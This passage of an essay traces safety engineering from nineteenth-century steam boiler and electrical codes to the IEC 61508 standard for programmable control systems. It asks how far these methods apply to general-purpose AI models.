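# Applying safety engineering to general-purpose technologies, from steam boilers to AI models

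## What safety engineering assumes about a system

Safety engineers look for ways a technical system can injure people or damage property and the environment, and change the system until people will accept the remaining danger. They work in aviation, nuclear power, chemical plants, medical devices, cars and many other industries. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the discipline to around 1950 and to the risks of space flight and some military systems. Early practitioners studied failures such as a structure giving way or a chemical process overheating. Software later became a critical part of such systems, and methods for keeping it dependable date from the 1980s. Earlier practice mostly assumed that a system was safe if nothing in it had failed and it worked as intended, but engineers of self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft have more recently had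 to ask whether that is true.

Throughout these changes, safety engineers continued to study particular systems in particular places. General-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity, computers and now AI models differ because they have each been used in many industries at once, and the people who build them seldom know every use. How far the methods of safety engineering apply to these technologies depends on what those methods assume.

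### The basic terms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard loosely, as a "potential source of harm". In the narrower sense used here, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dose rate. This is close to the definition in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on hazard analysis, and it is useful because it separates what designers can control from what they cannot. In their example, the engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, or perhaps the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. By the same reasoning, a failed brake is only a possible cause of a hazard, and "aircraft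 in flight" is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly to do its job.

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The likelihood depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often something triggers the harm, and how well people can avoid or limit it. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, given society's current values. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so no product is absolutely safe, and whether a product counts as safe can change with technology or public expectations. The guide advises against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add nothing. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example, because a buyer may take the word "safety" as a guarantee.

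A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The British defence standard on the subject defines it in much the same way. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, gives the standard's definition, under which the argument has to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a machine in general would not meet this definition, because the definition requires both a specific application and a specific environment.

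### The usual sequence of work

Standards differ between industries, but the work follows much the same order, beginning with a description of the system and its use. ISO/IEC start with the likely users, including those at greater risk because of age, disability or poor literacy, then cover the supplier's intended use and foreseeable misuse. Analysts also have to draw a boundary around the system, and Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over.

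Analysts next look for hazards over the whole life of the product, from installation to disposal. They rate the risk of each hazard and compare it with what is tolerable. Where the risk is too high, they set safety requirements, often by restating the hazard as something the system must prevent. If the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, one requirement is that they keep that separation, and another states what must happen if they do not. ISO/IEC also rank the ways to reduce risk. Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. This is because even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions.

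Verification means checking that the finished system meets its requirements. The developer does much of this work because it requires detailed knowledge of the design, but McDermid and colleagues observe that independent scrutiny generally increases with the potential for harm.

The safety case brings all of this together. Under the ASEMS procedure, British defence projects begin the case at the concept stage and issue reports at milestones such as user trials, production and entry into service. The case may be a few pages for low-risk equipment or an extensive file for a nuclear licence. Its conclusion may be that the system is not safe enough, and the duty holder then has to decide whether to use it anyway.

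Safety monitoring continues throughout a system's life. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, requires the office in charge of a system to keep tracking hazards after it enters the field, including changes in users, interfaces and missions. AcqNotes, a defence procurement reference site, includes the passage in *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"*. The British procedure has similar triggers for reopening a safety case, including a new role for the equipment, a new operating environment, and use beyond the original design intent.

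### Four techniques for finding hazards

Hazard analysis is a structured search for a system's hazards and their causes. Four techniques are common. The examples for the first three use an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate.

Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down to its causes. For the pump, the top of the tree might be an overdose that nobody notices. The analyst asks which failures, alone or in combination, would cause it, then asks the same about each of those failures until every branch ends in a basic fault, such as a sticking valve.

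Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists how each part can fail and traces what each failure does to the whole system. For example, a valve can stick open and let through too much of the drug, or stick shut and let through none.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts use a short list of guidewords to look for deviations from what the designers intended. For the flow of a drug to a patient, "omission" suggests no flow when the patient needs it, "commission" a flow when there should be none, "too much" an overdose, and "other than" the wrong drug.

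Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is newer, and it treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which people or software give commands and receive feedback. Third, they look for commands that would be unsafe, and fourth, they work out how such commands could come about, or how a safe command could go unexecuted. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

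- the controller does not give it when the system needs it;
- the controller gives it when it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

The context decides which commands belong on the list. An automatic braking command that an aircraft needs on landing is dangerous during take-off.

Leveson and Thomas developed their method, STPA, in opposition to older methods, which they say divide a system into parts, study each part separately and add up the results. On their account, that works when the parts behave independently and accidents come from breakage. It works badly for software. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its unfolding legs produced false sensor signals, which the software interpreted as a touchdown. It shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. This is a good argument for looking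 beyond component failures. They also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. That claim deserves more caution because it comes from the method's own advocates, and the handbook supports it mainly by citing presentations at workshops on the method.

### A worked example

A fault tree also lets engineers calculate. Suppose that the pump gives too high a dose in 1 use in 1,000, and that its alarm fails 1 time in 100. (These figures, and the others in this example, are illustrative.) An undetected overdose needs both failures at once, so the analyst multiplies the two:

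1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

If one infusion in 100,000 led to an undetected overdose, a hospital that ran 50,000 infusions a year would expect one such overdose every two years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is, which this calculation leaves out. The same size of overdose might do little harm with saline but kill a patient with a strong opioid.

The result holds only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the pump and the alarm read the same sensor. A sensor fault could then both cause an overdose and silence the alarm. If the alarm stayed silent in half of all overdoses, the rate of overdoses without an alarm would be 1 in 2,000, fifty times the first figure. Yet a technician who tested the alarm separately might see it fail only 1 time in 100. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from a single cause.

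Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 case involving an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke in such an event, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. The system's valves could not move, so the smoke had no effective way out of the cabin.

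### Four assumptions

Each step of the sequence relies on facts that someone has to supply. Safety engineering therefore assumes four things about a system: it has a known function, it works in a known setting, its users are known, and someone is responsible for the whole system.

An analyst can call a dose wrong only if there is a right one. To identify failures, FMEA requires a defined function for each part, and to identify deviations, HAZOP requires a defined intention. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge this requirement when they consider applying the idea of deviation to AI. The idea works for conventional systems, up to a point, because their scope is narrow enough for engineers to say what the system is deviating from.

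The setting matters just as much. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked as its designers intended, but cars on a ferry move with their engines off. The rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Some industries now write the setting down in advance. For self-driving vehicles, the "operational design domain" covers conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather.

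Analysts who know who will use a system can tell which protections will work. An employer can train people, enforce procedures and make staff wear protective equipment. ISO/IEC point out that these controls may be missing in a home or a public place, where some users may be unable to understand the hazard. The same risk may therefore be tolerable in a workshop but not in a kitchen.

Under the ASEMS procedure, the person with formally delegated responsibility for safety keeps ultimate ownership of the safety case, even if contractors write most of it or change over the life of the system. A regulator's approval does not transfer that responsibility. The rule has an engineering reason as well as a legal one. Hazards like the silenced alarm arise from interactions between parts, and the supplier of a single part has little reason to look for them.

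None of the four assumptions holds perfectly, and the standard methods leave some room for that. Analysts consider predictable misuse, can cover several minor variants of a system in one report, and reopen the safety case when the system's role changes. These allowances work for a system with a few uses, or with one use that changes gradually. With more uses or larger changes, analysts have to redo much of the analysis.

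McDermid and colleagues illustrate how the risk controls a system needs depend on where it is used, with the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it may work in close contact with frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force it can exert when it touches someone and particular attention to the dependability of its control software. In the factory, the people in danger are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it on again from a safe distance. The example is a thought experiment with no accident record behind it, but the point is hard to dispute, because a switch for maintenance staff would not protect a care home resident who stumbles against the robot.

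### General-purpose technologies

A system used in two settings needs two safety analyses, and some technologies, which economists call general-purpose technologies, have thousands of settings. In *General-Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) write that a few of these, including the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, appear to have driven whole eras of technical progress and growth. Such technologies are used in many sectors, have inherent potential for technical improvement, and bring "innovational complementarities". The working-paper version, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, explains that this last term means that research and development in the industries that use the technology becomes more productive as the technology advances.

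The definition is about growth, but each part of it affects safety work. Pervasiveness weakens the assumptions that the setting and users are known. The maker of an electric motor cannot list every lathe, lift and hospital pump that will contain one, or the people who will stand next to them. Because the technology keeps improving, an analysis of this year's version may not fit next year's. New inventions in the industries that use the technology create hazards that did not exist when the maker did the safety work. Responsibility for the whole system is also weaker, because the motor's maker and the lift's builder each know their own product, but neither necessarily knows enough about both products.

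A boiler has the same function, holding steam under pressure, whether the steam drives a loom or a ship, so an engineer can define its failure without knowing how it will be used. A general-purpose AI model takes on whatever task its user writes, so its maker has no single function against which to define failure. McDermid and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks for such models concentrate on what a model can do ("upstream" safety, in their terms) and pay less attention to where people apply it ("downstream").

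## Steam and electricity: the first safety codes across trades, 1800 to 1930

A boiler does the same job in every trade, but engineers, insurers and governments took most of the nineteenth century to make boilers reasonably safe. James Watt ran his engines at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi) because he thought steam at higher pressure was too likely to cause explosions. Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed engines that used higher-pressure steam to push the piston directly. These engines were more powerful and cheaper to run, and steamboats were their first widespread use.

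Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, told this history to software engineers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992). The engineering society IEEE PSES reprinted the paper in its *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* in 2021. Leveson cites the US Commissioner of Patents, who counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 that killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097.

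Engine makers added safety valves, which let out steam at a set pressure, and lead plugs that melted when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers did not yet understand how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They also designed for careful, capable operators, but actual operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices.

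### The steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. According to a popular theory, water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. The Institute's team disproved this and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers learned of these findings. The Institute printed 500 copies of its report, and a wider public saw the results only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents summarised them in a report with a print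 run of 10,000.

Several states passed inspection laws, beginning with Alabama in 1826. These had little effect because they covered only travel within each state, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress acted in 1838, after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Under the act, federal judges appointed inspectors, who were to examine boilers twice a year for a $5 fee from the boat's owner. The act did not specify what they should look for, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

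The act of 1852 was much more specific. It set up a federal inspection service and required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which the inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Working pressure could not exceed 110 psi. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat had to have an adequate supply of water to its boilers and a safety valve in a locked case.

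Langlois and colleagues tested the effect of both acts on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860. The explosion rate was falling long before the first act. It went from 0.080 explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew in 1825 to 0.024 in 1838 and 0.006 in 1851. Using a statistical model that allows for this trend, the age of the boats and crowding on board, they found a measurable effect only for the 1852 act. Their estimate implies that it led to about 65 per cent fewer explosions than there would otherwise have been.

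The size of that effect is less certain than its direction. The data cover only eight years after the act, and steamboats were getting better equipment at the same time. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a separate pump that kept working at the dock. The model also gave significant, though weaker, results when Langlois and colleagues set the act's date to 1854 or 1856. Still, these problems don't easily account for the contrast between the two acts, and the obvious difference is that inspectors under the 1852 act had a test to perform.

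### State standards in France, insurers in Britain

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz contrasts French and British policy on steam boilers in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. France could impose national standards from 1823, before it had suffered any accidents of its own, because it had only about 200 steam engines. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament took up the question in 1817, and a new standard would either have condemned many of them or given their owners an unfair advantage. British industrialists also argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that sensible owners already wanted to prevent explosions.

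The French rules called for a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two metal plates that would melt if the steam became too hot. In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the boiler wall:

t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres, and n the highest working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed a wall 10.2 mm thick, and one two metres across at the same pressure needed 17.4 mm. The formula was the same whatever the steam was used for. Fressoz believes it is the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object.

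France had few people to enforce its boiler rules. One mining engineer in each of the country's 90 or so departments inspected boilers once a year, and only from the outside. The thick walls were meant to make up for the limited inspections, since a boiler with a large margin of strength could corrode for years before it became dangerous.

In Britain, a group of Manchester industrialists led by the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in 1854 to prevent boiler explosions and keep the government out of their factories. It offered members five inspections a year but no insurance, because Fairbairn feared that insured owners would become careless. The association had fewer than 2,000 boilers under its control in the 1860s. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to start an insurance company, which covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. Competitors followed, and by the 1880s insurers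 covered about half the boilers in Britain.

These companies mainly inspected boilers. One charged 20 shillings a year per boiler, 17 for inspection and 3 for insurance. Their engineers visited each boiler five times a year, went inside it once, tracked corrosion and proposed repairs. French inspectors mostly checked that the required devices were present. Fressoz notes that the insurers wanted owners to be liable because liable owners bought policies, while French mining engineers tended to blame workers because a badly maintained boiler reflected badly on the engineer who had inspected it.

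Fressoz concludes that the insurers did the better job on boilers, but only for their own customers. In the 1860s Britain and France each had about 6 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, while insured British boilers had about 2. He judges that uninsured British boilers were more dangerous than the average French one. The British rate fell from the 1870s as insurance spread, and by 1882–92 the two countries were level on explosions, though not on deaths.

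| Country, 1882–92 | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

This evidence has three limitations. Britain kept no register of boilers, so its rates rely on insurers' estimates of the total, as Fressoz acknowledges. Owners who paid for insurance may already have been more careful. And his yearly comparison starts in 1864, but France abolished both the thickness rule and the compulsory annual inspection in January 1865, so it gives little evidence of how the strict French system performed in its first four decades. The comparison is mostly between British insurance and a French system that was coming to resemble it, as French owners set up inspection associations on the Manchester model.

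Fressoz finds that the state standard worked better for gas. Early British gasworks stored gas in sacks and old beer barrels, while the first Paris works had to use fireproof materials and guide rods. London did not set up a board to oversee its gasworks until 1872. Fressoz also doubts that the French rules held back invention. The thickness formula penalised wide boilers, which seems to have encouraged Julien Belleville to develop a boiler that heated water in narrow tubes. The Royal Navy later bought his boilers for its cruisers.

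### The American boiler code

American boilers other than those on steamboats had neither a national standard nor a strong inspection system. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, produced the Hartford Standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association later adopted them, as Brennan records in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But Fressoz finds that Hartford failed to attract customers and reduce the risk as the British insurers had. Many American boilers powered sawmills scattered through forests, where machinery was poor and inspectors seldom came. The British insurers' success therefore also depended on having boiler owners whom inspectors could reach and who had some reason to buy insurance.

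Typical boiler pressure settings rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). It also counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the 1880s, the society's first decade. On 20 March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117, by ASME's count. The date comes from *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's magazine, *The Locomotive*, although ASME's histories put the explosion ten days earlier.

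Massachusetts responded with a five-person Board of Boiler Rules. Its first rules were brief, limiting cast-iron boilers to 25 psi, for example, and covering details such as plugs and rivets. The board was a state body, although ASME's history presents it as the society's own. The Massachusetts General Laws' *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (2021) still requires it to make or adopt boiler rules.

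One state's rules were of limited use to manufacturers who sold boilers in many states. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a national code, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it. The resulting 114-page book, ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914), gave rules for building stationary boilers and setting their working pressures. ASME had no power to enforce the code, but states and provinces could write it into law, and 49 of the 50 US states and every Canadian province eventually adopted parts of it. In Massachusetts, the state's board now takes its rules for power boilers directly from ASME, in *522 CMR 2.00*.

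Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of promoting state control of boiler design. According to ASME, several railroad managers wanted inspection requirements different from those for stationary boilers. They had a reasonable case, because a locomotive's boiler shakes as it runs and rarely stays in one place for long. The 1914 rules covered only stationary boilers, and steamboats had been under federal law since 1838. The common boiler code therefore applied to shoe factories, mills and hospitals, but not to every trade that used steam.

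### Two codes for electricity

In the 1880s, Thomas Edison campaigned against high-voltage electricity as a danger to the public and favoured low voltage, much as Watt had favoured low-pressure steam. Elihu Thomson, another inventor, also thought high voltage dangerous, but he proposed to make it safe with protective devices and expected companies with good devices to gain a commercial advantage. Leveson considers Thomson's approach more practical because Watt and Edison only delayed technologies that people wanted.

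Fire insurers did much of the early work on electrical safety. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago world's fair, founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products for insurers. Insurers and engineers had by then published several competing sets of wiring rules, which they merged into the National Electrical Code in 1897. The laboratory tested products before anyone knew which buildings they would go into, and the code set rules for installing them.

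The National Electrical Code was about fire and did little to protect a lineman on a pole or a clerk who touched a faulty switch. Congress authorised the Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement agency, to study these dangers, and the work began in 1913. The agency published a revised National Electrical Safety Code for trial in 1916 and explained it in *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918), which also lists 100 accidents from 1913. In one, a man died while making a telephone call because a supply wire had touched the telephone line. The doctor who came to help also died when he picked up the same telephone to call for assistance.

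Those deaths happened because two companies' wires touched. A telephone company could not have prevented them by making better telephones, so the companies needed shared rules on how far apart to hang their wires. Manufacturers also wanted a single code, because a guard that met one state's rules might fail another's.

Even so, the code is divided by setting. Part 1 covers power stations, Part 2 overhead and underground lines, Part 3 equipment in factories and similar places, and Part 4 working practices. The first two parts rely more on training, because the people near the equipment are mostly electrical workers. Part 3 requires more physical guards, since a factory hand may know nothing about electricity and have other work to do. The division also suited the authorities that would use the code, since utility commissions had no concern with Part 3 and labour commissions seldom dealt with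 Part 2.

The Bureau of Standards asked these bodies to adopt the code by administrative order rather than by statute, so that they could revise it easily. Insurers also enforced the code through their inspectors, who raised an employer's premium for each missing safeguard and charged more for the more dangerous omissions.

### What a common code could cover

A common boiler code was possible largely because a pressure of 100 psi means the same in a hospital as in a weaving shed. In either place, an engineer can calculate the stress on the boiler wall from the pressure and the diameter. The hydrostatic test also works for any boiler. If a sound boiler holds water at 150 psi, an inspector has good reason to expect it to hold at 100 psi.

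Boiler safety also depended on factors other than pressure. Corrosion lowers the pressure a boiler can withstand, and low water lets the metal overheat even when the gauge reads normal. Both depend on how people use and maintain the boiler, and the dockside explosions had a cause peculiar to boats. The same construction rules could apply across trades, but inspection, maintenance and training had to take place wherever the boiler was used, and the insurers' success came from this on-site work.

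Voltage can be measured too, but it is a poorer guide to harm. One accident in the 1918 list killed a man who reached for a lamp in his garage with damp hands while standing on a wet floor. The electric company said the voltage was no more than 110, the ordinary household supply. This helps explain why the electrical code divided its rules by place and by the people likely to be there.

### Steam engines, software and AI

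Leveson wrote her paper because she thought software engineers were repeating the history of the boiler. Boilers had lagged behind engines, and she thought methods for building software lagged behind computer hardware. In both fields, there was no scientific account of why things failed, people did dangerous work without enough training, and operators took the blame for accidents. She points out that at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the computer was printing alarms hours late when the staff had minutes to decide.

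Leveson's closest parallel concerns safety devices based on a mistaken theory. Engineers protect hardware from random breakdowns by running several copies of a part and taking the majority result. Some software developers copied the idea by having separate teams write the same program, and claimed very high reliability in aircraft on that basis. The claim assumes that the programs fail independently. Leveson cites a series of experiments that cast doubt on this, so the method may leave a common-cause failure in place while appearing to remove it. She recommends simple designs that engineers can check. Her good example is a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code, and her bad example is a British system with 100,000.

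The comparison works better for the habits of a young industry than for the remedy, because software has nothing like pressure. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that looks almost the same, so a tester cannot run it at one and a half times its normal load and conclude that it is safe at every lower load. Leveson identifies a further difference, though she uses it for another purpose. A program, she writes, turns a general-purpose computer into a special-purpose machine. The engineers of a reactor's shutdown program can therefore still say what it is supposed to do. A general-purpose AI model is also software, but it remains general-purpose after its developer has finished it.

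People arguing about AI law have since used the steamboat acts as a precedent, including in debates over California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It left many technical details to officials, much as Congress in 1838 left each inspector to decide what "safe" meant. The argument from this comparison is that lawmakers should write precise rules with expert help, put one national body in charge, and regulate how people use AI as well as how companies build it. Congress took the last two steps for steamboats in 1871, when it centralised inspection and let inspectors limit passenger numbers.

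The river data support the call for precision, since the vague act had no measurable effect and the detailed one probably saved lives. But the detailed act came after the Franklin Institute's experiments, and it gave inspectors a quantity directly related to whether a boiler would burst. Computing operations are just as easy to count, but they are a much weaker guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and the same model may be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Precise rules can also be wrong. When France required boiler owners to keep the second safety valve under lock, the industrial society of Mulhouse refused to apply the decree strictly, because nobody could check whether a locked valve had stuck.

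## Computers in control systems: a generic standard and its sector versions, 1970 to 2010

Programmable controllers, small industrial computers that switch valves, motors and signals, came into use around 1970. The same controller could run a refinery, a train or a ventilator, and the program that engineers loaded into it determined what it did in each. Engineers can calculate from a boiler's dimensions whether it will hold a given pressure, but they had no such calculation for a programmable controller.

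Controllers replaced panels of relays, which engineers understood well. A basic guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, describes a simple system of a few switches that cut the power to a motor. Engineers can list every way each part of such a system might fail and work out what the system would then do. With most programmable systems, they cannot do this in practice or test every possible behaviour.

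### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures come from physical processes such as wear and corrosion. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but a company with thousands of relays can count the failures and work out a rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in a specification, a design, a program or a maintenance procedure, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. If a shutdown program ignores any temperature above 500 degrees, it will do so every time, in every plant that uses it and on any backup computer that runs the same program.

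In the 1970s designers concentrated on random failures, according to an overview of the subject by IEC (2022). It also summarises a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems on machinery and chemical plants. The investigators sorted the incidents by the stage of work at which the main cause arose:

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
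| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

About two-thirds of the systems therefore had the fault before anyone used them. The sample is small and leaves out transport and medicine, but it suggests that more durable components would have prevented only a minority of the incidents.

### The life cycle in IEC 61508

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a booklet on industrial microprocessors in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. Users of the guidelines wanted a standard for all industries, and IEC published one, IEC 61508, in 1998. The second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), applies to these systems "irrespective of the application". IEC's basic guide gives examples as different as crane load indicators,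 railway signals, aircraft flight controls and radiotherapy machines.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A sensor that switches off an overheating motor provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard without responding to anything, so it falls outside the standard.

The standard organises the work as a life cycle. It starts with the usual scope, hazard analysis and safety requirements, which here cover the whole installation. Engineers then divide these requirements between the computer-based systems and other protection, such as a mechanical relief valve. Before they build anything, they also plan how people will install, check, operate and maintain the system. The later phases run from construction and validation to modification and disposal. The standard treats modification as a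 phase with its own procedure, which makes sense given that a fifth of the incidents in the British study came from later changes.

Engineers must state what each safety function has to do and how dependably it has to do it. The basic guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis shows that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment sets the required dependability, which rises with the severity of the possible injury and with how often workers open the cover. Both requirements apply to the whole chain, from the switch on the cover to the brake.

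### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. The standard has one scale for functions that act occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that act often or all the time, such as controlling an aircraft's flaps.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
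|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The IEC does not let engineers claim better than the lower limits of level 4 for a single system. It regards those limits as the best currently achievable with relatively complex technology.

Suppose that pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once in 10 years, and that the vessel will burst unless a shutdown system acts. The company has decided that it can tolerate 5 such accidents in 100,000 years. (These figures are illustrative.) The largest acceptable chance of failure is the tolerable accident rate divided by the rate of dangerous demands:

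(5/100,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 5/10,000

The shutdown system may fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands, which falls within level 3. If the same system protected a reactor where pressure rose dangerously once a year, it could fail at most 5 times in 100,000 demands, which would require level 4. Both plants might use the same controller, valve and program. A level therefore applies to a safety function in a particular setting, and a controller's maker cannot choose it without knowing where the controller will be used.

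One system often performs several safety functions at different levels. Unless its designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent, the rules for the highest level apply to the whole system. This makes it expensive to put a critical function and many minor ones on one computer.

### What a level means for software

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but they rarely have comparable records for a new program, so they could try to test it instead. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the shutdown system in the example fails no more than 5 times in 10,000 demands, they would need about 6,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure. That may be feasible with a simulator. For a level 3 function in continuous use, the same confidence would require 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine.

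IEC's solution was to prescribe working methods. For each level, the standard recommends or highly recommends certain techniques to software developers. These include testing each module separately, following rules for writing code, analysing the code without running it, and proving mathematically that it meets its specification. A developer who follows the methods for level 3 has evidence of careful work, but has not measured how often the program fails.

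In *SILs and Software* (2005), Bishop, a software reliability specialist, traces this arrangement to the HSE guidelines. Their drafters thought that probability could not deal with systematic failures, so they used integrity levels instead. IEC later attached failure rates to the levels, which implied that the listed techniques would achieve those rates. Bishop objects that this link has "no technical basis". Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the argument circular. Developers follow a recommended process because they cannot measure the software's failure rate, but without that measurement it is hard to tell whether the process worked.

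The second edition, published five years after Bishop's article, includes what amounts to a reply. IEC accepts that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, and says that its requirements rest on practical experience and judgement from industry. Developers who meet all the requirements may claim that a safety function has reached its target. IEC is honest about where the requirements come from, but it lets developers make this claim without showing that it is true.

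Bishop tested the link on a real project whose developers had followed a process for level 1. Their program had 200,000 lines of new code. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. He then used a formula for the worst failure rate that those faults could cause:

λ ≤ N / (e × T)

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures per hour, N the number of dangerous faults left, T the hours of testing, and e about 2.718. The formula assumes that developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that the pattern of use stays the same. After 1,060 hours of testing, the worst-case rate is one dangerous failure in about 2,900 hours if one fault remains, and one in about 1,400 hours if two remain. Level 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

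The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, a record consistent with the estimate but far too short to demonstrate level 1. The equipment still met the system's safety requirements, because other measures limited the harm that a software failure could do. This was one project, though Bishop considers its data fairly typical of level 1 work. He also points out that a process that leaves 3 faults in every 1,000 lines will leave 3,000 in a program of a million lines. The standard's list of techniques takes no account of program size.

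Bishop does argue that the stricter methods at higher levels are justified to some degree, because moving from level 1 to level 4 means cutting dangerous faults by a factor of about 1,000. The ranking of the levels is therefore easier to defend than the failure rates attached to them. He also asked for separate terms for the dependability of a safety function and the quality of the software behind it. The 2010 edition partly did this with "systematic capability", a rating of how far an individual component can be trusted not to have systematic failures.

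The formula's assumption about use matters especially when a technology moves between industries. Thousands of hours of operation in a refinery provide little evidence about faults that only a railway's inputs would trigger, so a new use can reset T to near zero.

### Basic, group and product standards

The American electrical code of 1916 put its rules for every setting in one book. ISO, the general international standards body, and IEC instead divide this work among committees, and their guides set out three tiers of safety standards:

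- a basic safety standard gives concepts and requirements that apply to a wide range of products;
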